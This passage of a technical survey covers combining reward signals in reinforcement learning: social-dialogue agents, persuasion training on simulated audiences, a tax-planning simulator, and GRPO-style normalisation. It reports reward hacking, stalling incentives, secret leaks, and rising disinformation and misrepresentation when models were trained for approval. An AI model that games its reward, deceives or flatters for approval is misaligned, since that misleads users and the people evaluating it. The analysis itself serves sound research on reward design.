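On SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, the trained policy reached an average goal score of 7.81, against 6.76 for imitation alone. Giving every utterance the full episode score lowered the policy's score to 5.61, below that of imitation alone. The score also fell, to 6.69, when GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation.

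Yu and colleagues kept the relationship and knowledge signals as auxiliary signals because they raised the goal score. Training on the goal signal alone gave a goal score of 7.21. Adding believability as a fourth signal cut the score to 6.30, perhaps because believability has little to do with reaching the goal and made the reward model's task harder. This way of choosing signals treats a good relationship as a means to an end, and a designer who valued it for its own sake might accept a lower goal score to keep it.

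### Whether more signals reduce reward hacking

Yu and colleagues claim that using several signals also reduces reward hacking. They count an improvement as hacking if it depends on a particular conversation partner or judge, or disappears when people do the scoring. Their policy outscored the version trained on the goal alone with all five partners they tried, by 0.10 to 0.84 points. It also scored higher under all five judges, but these were all language models and could share the same biases.

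Human ratings provide a more independent check, and they support the claim much less. GPT-4o rated the three-signal policy 0.60 points above the goal-only policy (7.81 against 7.21), while human raters put the difference at 0.09 (5.89 against 5.80). The gap between GPT-4o's rating and the human rating was therefore larger for the three-signal policy, at 1.92 points against 1.41, whereas one would expect it to be smaller if the extra signals had reduced hacking. Each policy had only 28 rated conversations, so the true difference in human ratings could be larger or smaller than 0.09. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores does favour the claim, as it rose from 0.754 to 0.866 with the extra signals.

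The policy's utterances also grew longer, from an average of 52 words with the goal signal alone to 77 with all three signals. Yu and colleagues interpret this as richer conversation. The utterances may also have grown because language-model judges rate length more highly than people do, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Secret-keeping, which was left out of the reward, gives a clearer warning. Across SOTOPIA's full set of 90 scenarios, its average score was −0.06 after training on the goal alone, −0.03 after training on either relationship or knowledge alone, and −0.61 after training on all three. Only the combination produced the leaks, and three other sets of weights made them worse, with scores as low as −1.31. Rewarding a character for relationships, knowledge and goals together may well lead it to trade secrets, though nobody tested this explanation. The average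 across all seven signals still rose from 3.80 to 3.94, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

### Removing one signal at a time

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, measured what each signal contributes by training without it. Their full reward has six signals for every utterance. Two concern the goal: whether the utterance advances it, and whether the tactic suits the situation. Relational attunement covers tact and attention to the other person's feelings. The other three check that the character stays in persona, follows the thread of the conversation and speaks concisely. For each signal, a language model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria to fit the moment, and the signal's value $r_{t,i}$ is the share that the utterance passes. The reward for turn $t$ is

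$$\tilde R_t = 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\, r_{t,i} \;+\; \begin{cases} R_{\text{outcome}} & \text{on the last turn}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the weights $w_{t,i}$ add up to 1 and change as the conversation develops. Training works on whole conversations, so an early remark can earn credit for something it makes possible ten turns later.

The tests used a policy with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-5.5 played the other character. A single language-model judge decided whether the policy had reached its goal and rated, on a scale from −1 to 1, how the other character's feelings towards the policy had changed.

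| Training reward | Goal reached | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| All six signals and the outcome | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |

Without the signal for goal advancement, the policy lost about three-quarters of the success rate it had gained from training. Without the signal for relational attunement, it lost only 1.5 points of success, but training on the other signals lowered its relationship score below that of the original model. A designer can't assume that a quality will stay at its starting level if the reward leaves it out. Removing any of the other three signals made a smaller difference. Wang and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times, but this doesn't measure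 variation between training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Including a relationship signal may not be enough either. When Wang and colleagues retrained a policy with the Sotopia-RL method, its success rate across four opponents rose from 42.3 to 48.6 per cent, but its relationship score fell from 0.311 to 0.260. Yu and colleagues had reported that the same method clearly improved relationships, but they used different scenarios and a different judge. The fall is weak evidence against Sotopia-RL because it comes from a competitor's re-run, and the relationship score rose slightly when Wang and colleagues tested on SOTOPIA's original 90 scenarios.

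The SocialRL reward formula may encourage a character to delay reaching its goal, because the conversation can end at that point and the per-turn rewards end with it. Suppose each utterance passes 80 per cent of its criteria, the outcome reward for success is 1, and the discount factor is 0.95, the value used in training. Succeeding on turn 5 is then worth about 1.9, and succeeding on turn 15 about 3.1. Delay therefore earns a higher reward unless the criteria catch it. The instructions for the conciseness signal tell the judge to penalise needless stalling, so preventing this depends on how reliably the judge recognises stalling.

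The two main measures also depend on choices that are not visible in the scores. The relationship judge scores only how warmly the other character feels towards the policy at the end, and is instructed to ignore whether that character got what they wanted. Successful flattery or undiscovered deception would therefore count as an improvement. The goal judge can be oddly strict. In one scenario, Ethan has to speed up a friend's slow play in a board game without offending him. When the original model played Ethan, the friend set himself a one-minute limit and the game sped up, but Ethan scored 0 because the idea was not his. The trained policy proposed a timer and scored 1. On a sample of 100 conversations, the automatic scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93 or higher for both measures. This is good evidence that the judges apply the definitions as people would, but it does not show that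 the definitions are the right ones.

### Winning over customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used approval from a simulated audience as the only reward. They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social-media posts based on news articles. GPT-4o mini played the audience of 20 people with different personalities.

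1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. Each member of the audience comments on both and picks one.
3. Training makes the more popular message more probable.
4. In one version of the method, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked their messages about new products, candidates and events against the source material. The results below are for the version that also learned from comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

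| Task and model | Gain (points) | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
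| | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In the other, Llama's posts contained much less disinformation after training. The paper's abstract makes the results seem more dramatic because it reports relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's posts, and because its sales and election figures pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another.

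Some of the changes were small inventions. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78. The audience saw only the messages, not the source material, so no simulated customer could catch a false claim, return the product or warn anyone else. The simulator did not penalise lying, and the reward included no signal for truthfulness.

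However, deception cannot account for most of the success. Llama's pitches won about 6 more comparisons per hundred, while the number containing a misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 per hundred. Most of the gain must have come from better writing or from persuasion that GPT-4o did not flag. The result is still worrying because the rates rose even though nobody trained the models to deceive. The count of harms also depends on a political judgement, since populist rhetoric made up the largest share of flagged messages and many voters would not consider it harmful.

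El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), compared with 55.9 per cent for the simulated customers. The simulator predicted people well on this narrow question, so a policy that learns to win over simulated customers can also win over real ones.

### Workers and a tax planner

The simulated people in an economic simulator can also learn. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trains workers to make themselves as well off as possible under the current taxes, while a planner learns to set taxes that raise the welfare of the whole economy.

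The workers live in a small grid world, where they collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. They differ in how much they earn from a house. Those who earn a lot learn to buy materials and build, and the others learn to gather and sell. The utility of worker $i$ at time $t$ depends on coins $C$ and accumulated labour $L$:

$$u_{i,t} = \frac{C_{i,t}^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L_{i,t}, \qquad \eta>0$$

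The parameter $\eta$ makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. A worker's reward at each step is the change in this utility. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulator shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner observes trades and incomes but not skills. Its reward is the change in welfare.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable, because every change in the tax rates changes the workers' rewards for the same actions. If taxes and labour costs are high before the workers have learned to earn, they may stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in labour costs first and taxes later. They set tax rates at random to begin with, so that the workers learned to respond to many schedules, and started training the planner only after that.

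The researchers mainly compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they can keep more or less of each extra coin. In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the grid world with four workers, it raised one measure of welfare by over 8 per cent and another by over 12 per cent compared with the Saez taxes. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The comparison was fair to the formula because the researchers tried many elasticities and used the one that gave the best result.

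The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response does not affect anyone else. In the grid world, a higher tax on the most skilled builder's bracket made that builder buy fewer materials. This lowered prices, so the poorest workers earned less, even though the higher rate did not apply to them.

### Two measures of welfare

The planner's reward was a welfare function, which turns the situation of everyone in the economy into one number. Zheng and colleagues used two. Income-weighted utility is the average of the workers' utilities, with each weighted by the inverse of the worker's income before tax, so that the poor count for more. The alternative multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by equality. Equality is a rescaled version of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. For $N$ workers with coins $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

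$$\text{equality} = 1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}, \qquad \text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}$$

It equals 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one worker has everything.

The two measures can rank economies differently. In an invented example, two economies each have two workers, no taxes and no savings, and $\eta = 0.5$, so utility is $2(\sqrt{C}-1)-L$.

| | Long hours | Short hours |
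|---|---|---|
| Coins | 25 and 49 | 16 and 36 |
| Labour | 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 |
| Utilities | 2 and 6 | 4 and 8 |
| Productivity | 74 | 52 |
| Equality | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Equality × productivity | 50 | 32 |
| Income-weighted utility | 3.4 | 5.2 |

The economy with long hours is richer and more equal, so it scores higher on equality times productivity. But both workers have higher utility with short hours, because the extra coins do not make up for the extra work. Unlike income-weighted utility, the product omits the disutility of labour, so a planner trained on it would be rewarded for pushing people to work longer.

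The product also contains a strong judgement about the rich. If the workers are in order from poorest to richest, with coins $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(N)}$, some algebra gives

$$\text{equality}\times\text{productivity}=\frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N-k)\,x_{(k)}$$

With four workers, an extra coin adds 2 to the total if it goes to the poorest, 1.33 if it goes to the second poorest, 0.67 if it goes to the second richest, and nothing if it goes to the richest. Some people would accept those weights, but the weights are hard to guess from a phrase like "a balance between equality and productivity".

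The two measures also ranked the tax schedules differently in the experiments. Income-weighted utility was always higher under the Saez taxes than under a simplified version of the US federal schedule, whereas equality times productivity was often higher under the federal schedule, especially with ten workers. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that, compared with an economy without taxes, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. The product of the two rises by about 31 per cent, but this is an improvement only for someone who accepts that trade-off between equality and productivity.

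### Language models in the economy

Later simulators give some of these roles to language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set taxes and reports a better social outcome than the Saez formula, with more equality and little loss of productivity. Language models can also simulate the public. Zheng and colleagues considered only rational workers, who try to maximise their own utility. The couriers in Ren and colleagues' simulated city, by contrast, bought scooters they never rode, a mistake that a utility maximiser would soon learn to avoid. Language models can also argue, mislead each other and explain their choices, as El and Zou's customers did when they commented on the pitches.

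Whether such behaviour resembles that of real people depends on the question. El and Zou cite an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's predicted effects for 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. They also cite warnings that such simulations can misrepresent real behaviour and amplify biases from the models' training. Answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to work overtime or declare an income, and a language model may not make the same mistakes as taxpayers.

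### Responses that the simulator leaves out

Data from before a policy may not show how people will behave under it, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem because the workers adapt to every new tax schedule. The workers did find at least one response that nobody had programmed. When the planner taxed middle incomes heavily and some higher incomes lightly, high earners learned to earn little in one year and a lot in the next.

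To see why this pays, suppose, with invented rates, that income up to 39 coins is untaxed, income between 39 and 160 is taxed at 60 per cent, and anything above that at 20 per cent. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 133 in total. Earning 39 in the first year and 261 in the second gives the same total income, but the tax is only 93. The trick did not appear under the federal schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings therefore lead to more tax. The planner's own schedule created the loophole, but it still produced higher welfare after the workers had exploited it.

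The planner could account for this response because the simulator allowed it. Workers in the grid world cannot emigrate, hide income, set up a company, retire early or vote for a different government, as real taxpayers can. Training will tend to favour high rates where simulated people cannot avoid the tax, even though real people may be able to.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. With a single tax rate $t$ and elasticity $e$, suppose that total income is proportional to $(1-t)^e$. Revenue is then proportional to

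$$t\,(1-t)^e, \qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad t=\frac{1}{1+e}$$

Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the incomes and taxes in their simulated economy, but the Saez formula produced the best welfare with a value of about 3. They attribute much of the difference to the effects that workers have on each other. At 0.87 the best single rate would be 53 per cent, and at 3 it would be 25 per cent. If the true elasticity were 3, a government that charged 53 per cent would collect about half of what it would at 25 per cent. A similar error could arise if real taxpayers have options that the simulator lacks.

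Zheng and colleagues call their results a first step that is not ready for use in real policy. They call for larger simulations calibrated to real data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which extended the approach to a pandemic, also does not endorse using its learned policies for real policymaking.

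## Putting signals on a common scale

Once designers have chosen their signals, they usually give each one a weight. A weight converts a signal into reward, so its meaning depends on the units of both. In Bista's drone reward, a weight of 2 on energy could mean 2 points per joule or 2 points per kilowatt-hour, which differ by a factor of 3.6 million. The effect of a weight also depends on how much the signal varies, how often the simulator gives it and how far ahead the agent looks.

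### Units and spread

In this invented example, a diabetes simulator tests four insulin policies on the same patient and reports time in the healthy glucose range and treatment cost. The last three columns all weight both signals by 1 and subtract the cost.

| Policy | Time in range | Cost | Total, range as a fraction | Total, range as a percentage | Total of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $4 | −3.5 | 46 | 0.08 |
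| B | 60% | $6 | −5.4 | 54 | −0.19 |
| C | 80% | $8 | −7.2 | 72 | 0.19 |
| D | 90% | $10 | −9.1 | 80 | −0.08 |

If the simulator reports time in range as a fraction, policy A wins because it is cheap, although it controls glucose worst. If it reports a percentage, D wins. The last column uses z-scores, which subtract each signal's mean and divide by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. The units cancel, and C wins. C isn't necessarily the best treatment, because z-scores count one standard deviation of glucose control as equal to one standard deviation of cost. Adding a very expensive fifth policy would change how much cost offsets a given improvement in glucose control.

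What counts in a sum is how much a signal varies between the behaviours under comparison. If every policy cost $1,000 more, all the totals would fall equally and the ranking would stay the same. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely each signal $R_i$ tracks a total $R$ that adds the signals up. If $\sigma_i$ is the signal's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total,

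$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, R) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Adding two uncorrelated signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5 gives a total with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The total has a correlation of 0.20 with the first signal and 0.98 with the second, so a policy trained on it will learn almost entirely from the second. The result can be worse if the signals conflict. If their correlation is −0.5, the first signal's correlation with the total is −0.33, so behaviour that raises the total will tend to lower the first signal, even though that signal has a positive weight.

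### Frequency and time horizon

A small reward at every step can outweigh a large one at the end. Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.1 a step for smooth driving and 10 for arriving after 500 steps. Without discounting, smooth driving is worth 50 points over the trip, five times as much as the delivery. At a discount factor of 0.99, seen from the start, smooth driving is worth 9.9 points and the delivery only 0.07, so the ratio grows to about 150. Designers can catch this imbalance by comparing discounted totals over a typical episode before they set the weights.

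The simulator's time step has a similar effect. Halving it to make the physics more accurate doubles the number of steps, which doubles the total from each per-step reward but leaves the reward for arrival unchanged. Multiplying each per-step signal by the length of the step prevents this. The discount factor also needs to be replaced with its square root to keep discounting simulated time at the same rate.

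### Fixed bounds, running z-scores and PopArt

The simplest way to rescale a signal is to fix its lowest and highest values in advance:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

The same behaviour then earns the same reward throughout training. However, a signal's influence depends on how much it varies between policies, which may be far less than the bounds allow. If treatment could cost up to $1,000 but the four policies above cost between $4 and $10, their rescaled costs differ by at most 0.006, while time in range differs by 0.4. Tighter bounds solve that problem, but clipping at the bounds discards every difference beyond them. Prakash and colleagues discarded such differences on purpose when they capped the stability reward for crystals.

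Running z-scores need no bounds. The program keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the values so far and uses $(r-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$. This discards the signal's absolute level and size, and the signal's weight relative to the others changes as the policy improves. For a signal that is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the penalty for a fall after rescaling is 2 points if half of all episodes end in one, but about 10 points if only 1 per cent do. That increase may suit a safety signal, but not a formatting check that the policy almost always passes. Subtracting the mean can also bring back the walking robot's incentive to fall early, because a step that earned a small positive reward may now earn a negative one. Many programs therefore divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

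PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2016, addressed a related problem in agents that learn many tasks. Earlier agents for Atari games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man was worth no more than eating a pellet. PopArt instead normalises the returns that a value network learns to predict. Each change to the running statistics would normally spoil the network's existing predictions, so the method adjusts its last layer to compensate. If the prediction is $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)+\mu$, where $h$ is the output of the earlier layers, and the statistics change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the new parameters are

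$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

and the prediction stays exactly the same. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues kept separate statistics for each of 57 Atari games and trained a single policy whose median score exceeded the human benchmark. The method discards the size of one task's returns relative to another's. This is harmless for game points, which are arbitrary, but not for two simulators that both report profit in dollars. PopArt also scales the return of a whole task, so it does not balance the signals inside one reward.

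### The share of episodes as a weight

Training across several simulators maximises the plain average of their returns only if each supplies the same number of episodes. If simulator $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of them, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i p_i\, J_i(\theta)$$

so the share acts exactly like a weight. A policy that spends 80 per cent of its episodes in a simulated shop and 20 per cent in a simulated household treats a point in the shop as worth four in the household.

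The team may not have chosen that ratio deliberately. If several simulators run side by side and one is three times as fast as each of the others, it supplies three times as many episodes. Episode length also matters if the update averages over steps instead of episodes. With equal numbers of 10-step shop episodes and 50-step household episodes, the household supplies five-sixths of the steps. A team that wants a weight of $w_i$ can multiply each episode's contribution by $w_i/p_i$, although the estimates for a simulator with few episodes will then be noisy.

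### Comparing attempts within a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics, has a built-in rescaling step.

1. The policy makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A scorer gives each attempt a total reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
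4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the size of each change.

For attempt $j$ in a group of $G$, with total reward $r_j$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group's mean takes the place of a value network, which makes GRPO simpler and cheaper than earlier methods.

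The division also alters the balance between tasks. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts and a yes/no reward, a task that the policy solves half the time produces both successes and failures in 99 per cent of groups, compared with 8 per cent for a task that it solves 1 per cent of the time. Even if both tasks get the same share of episodes, the easier one supplies about 13 times as many groups that the policy can learn from.

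Within a task, GRPO standardises only the total, so an imbalance between the signals remains. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained language models without an answer key, using two signals from the model's own output. The first, agreement, is the share of attempts that reach the same answer, and it lies between 0 and 1. The second, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for the next word are from uniform, and its scale depends on vocabulary size. When the researchers added the signals before normalising, self-certainty contributed roughly ten times as much as agreement to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters.

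### Standardising each signal first

MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, standardises every signal within the group before adding them. If $r_{ij}$ is signal $i$ for attempt $j$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_{i} \frac{r_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{i1},\dots,r_{iG})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{i1},\dots,r_{iG})}$$

Changing a signal's units no longer has any effect. With $K$ uncorrelated signals, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage in a large group, whatever its original spread.

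Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on a choice between 50 actions with three signals, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the less noisy signals slowly or not at all. The large spread in this test was mostly noise, so GRPO gave the most weight to the least reliable signal. They then trained language models to translate from English, with signals for accuracy and readability. GRPO lowered the accuracy score in all five comparisons. GPT-4o mini, which took no part in training, preferred the MO-GRPO translations to those of the original model in 68 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language. The range for GRPO was 33 to 66 per cent, though human readers might have judged both methods differently.

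Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same idea with weights and one more step. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, computes

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{i1},\dots,r_{iG})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{i1},\dots,r_{iG})}, \qquad \hat A_j = \frac{A_j-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

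The second formula standardises the advantages across the whole batch of tasks, so adding more signals does not make the updates larger. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The paper's example has two attempts and two yes/no rewards, each worth 1 point. In one group, the first attempt earns nothing and the second earns one of the rewards, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by $G-1$, as the paper does), which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. In another group, the second attempt earns both rewards, so the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71.

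| Totals in the group | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GDPO distinguishes the two cases because each reward that differs between the attempts contributes its own ±0.71. Training therefore pushes harder towards an attempt that earned both rewards.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish attempts that GRPO scores equally. In their example, three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one signal and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. Unequal weights would break the tie, but with equal weights the claim is mistaken, because each signal is 1 minus the other, so their standardised values are exact opposites and cancel to zero.

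Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the argument to continuous signals, which they used to train models to write image captions. They prove that, when the other attempts in a group stay the same, the advantage GRPO gives an attempt depends only on its total reward. An accurate caption that leaves things out can therefore get the same advantage as a complete caption with mistakes. This is not a fault if the signals' weights express what the designers want, because two captions with the same total are then equally good and training ought to treat them alike. Standardising each signal first replaces the designers' chosen trade-off between signals with one that depends on each signal's spread within the group.

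Standardising a signal can magnify trivial differences. If eight programs differ in running time by a thousandth of a second, standardising gives those differences as much influence as if they were ten seconds. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses a small constant in the denominator to stabilise signals that barely vary. This works only if the standard deviation is small compared with the constant. For signals measured on a meaningful scale, designers could set a minimum standard deviation based on the smallest difference they care about.

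### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For one of these, calling software tools, they used reward signals for correctness and format and repeated each training run five times. Average accuracy was 30.2 per cent with GRPO and 32.8 per cent with GDPO for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 39.2 and 40.9 per cent for one with 3 billion. The smaller model formatted 76.3 per cent of its answers correctly with GRPO and 80.7 per cent with GDPO.

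In mathematics, the signals paid for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in ten. The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME, a competition for high-school students:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
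|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 points on AIME, but neither method matched the accuracy of the models before training. Training made the policies much more concise but somewhat worse at the hardest problems.

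On programming tasks with three signals, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests. GDPO's error rates, the share of programs that failed to run, were 0.7 to 2 points lower, and fewer of its answers were too long. Other teams also report gains. Chen and colleagues found that GDPO improved accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2 per cent over GRPO. The gains are modest but consistent enough to make standardising each signal separately a reasonable default when signals have arbitrary scales.

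### How standardisation erases a small weight

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows why giving an auxiliary signal a small weight does not stop it from competing with the primary signal under GRPO when the task is hard. This applies, for example, when correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.1.

Consider a group of $n$ attempts in which none is correct and $K$ are short. With an auxiliary weight of $w$, the short attempts earn $w$ and the others earn 0. The mean is $wK/n$ and the standard deviation, this time dividing by $n$, is $w\sqrt{K(n-K)}/n$. The advantage of a short attempt is therefore

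$$A_{\text{short}} = \frac{w - wK/n}{w\sqrt{K(n-K)}/n} = \sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}$$

The weight cancels, so rewards of 0 and 0.1 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, or 0 and 0.001. If two of eight attempts are short, each short attempt has an advantage of 1.73 in all three cases.

This changes if one of the eight attempts is correct. Suppose that attempt is long, two others are short and wrong, and five are long and wrong. The rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are 2.62 for the correct attempt, −0.15 for the short ones and −0.46 for the rest. The small weight now works as the designer intended, and training slightly discourages a short wrong answer.

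The protection the weight gives therefore depends on how often a group contains a success. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of being correct, all eight fail in about 6 per cent of groups. If the chance is 5 per cent, all eight fail in 66 per cent of groups, and in those groups training rewards only brevity. The policy may then become so brief that it succeeds even less often, which makes such groups more common.

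Li and colleagues calculated the effect in a small model with three actions. One action earns nothing, one always earns the auxiliary reward, and one earns the primary reward with probability $\rho$. No action earns both. The table gives the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, at which training still settled on the action that earns the primary reward. The policy started with either an 85 per cent chance of choosing that action or a 60 per cent chance of choosing the auxiliary one.

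| Chance of primary success, $\rho$ | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, mostly primary at first | GRPO, mostly auxiliary at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A zero means that the auxiliary action won at every weight tested, down to a thousandth of the primary weight. At $\rho = 0.2$ or less, this happened from both starting points. On easy tasks GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight than expected rewards alone would justify, but a training set usually mixes easy and hard tasks, and the same weight has to be used for all of them. Li and colleagues calculated these thresholds numerically for groups of eight and do not present them as a theorem. Their training runs were consistent with the model, in that a weight of 0.1 on a misleading auxiliary signal prevented a collapse in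 one language model but not in a smaller one.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which restores the effect of the weight. A short attempt in the group with no correct answers then has an advantage of 0.075 at a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.75 at a weight of 1. But the original imbalance between signals also returns. When Liu and colleagues tried this in the tool-calling task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format, with 0% of its answers formatted correctly.

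GDPO applies the weights after standardising each signal, so a weight of 0.1 reduces the short attempt's advantage from 1.73 to 0.17. It then divides the advantages by their standard deviation across all tasks in the batch. If some attempts at other tasks succeed, the primary signal keeps that standard deviation large and the short attempt's advantage stays small. If no attempt in the batch succeeds, every advantage contains the same factor of 0.1, and the division cancels it. Even in a batch with some successes, the primary signal contributes nothing in a group without one, so training on that group still favours short attempts, but more slowly.

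## Rules for combining signals

Rescaling signals makes their sizes comparable, but designers still have to choose a rule for combining them. Researchers disagree about how much the resulting single number can represent.

### Whether one reward can represent several goals

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further and argued that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, serves to maximise reward. In their example, an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They acknowledged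 that agents can have several objectives, but argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents should receive the whole reward vector. They gave several reasons:

- A weighted sum can never select some good compromises, whatever the weights.
- No single number can represent a strict order of priority, in which any gain on the first goal outweighs everything else.
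- A fixed sum discards information. If a self-driving car learns from one reward that mixes travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, it has to retrain when fuel becomes expensive. A car that has learned about each signal separately can switch to another policy at once.
- Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and the value that the brain assigns to food rises when the animal is hungry.
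- An agent that maximises one number without limit is dangerous. The pebble collector resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

The first objection applies to weighted sums, but not to every single number. The product of two signals is also one number, and it can select compromises that a weighted sum misses. The second objection is correct for quantities that vary continuously. But if a simulator reports health and income between 0 and 1, to two decimal places, a weight of 101 on health and 1 on income reproduces the strict order exactly. With these weights, the smallest difference in health outweighs the largest difference in income.

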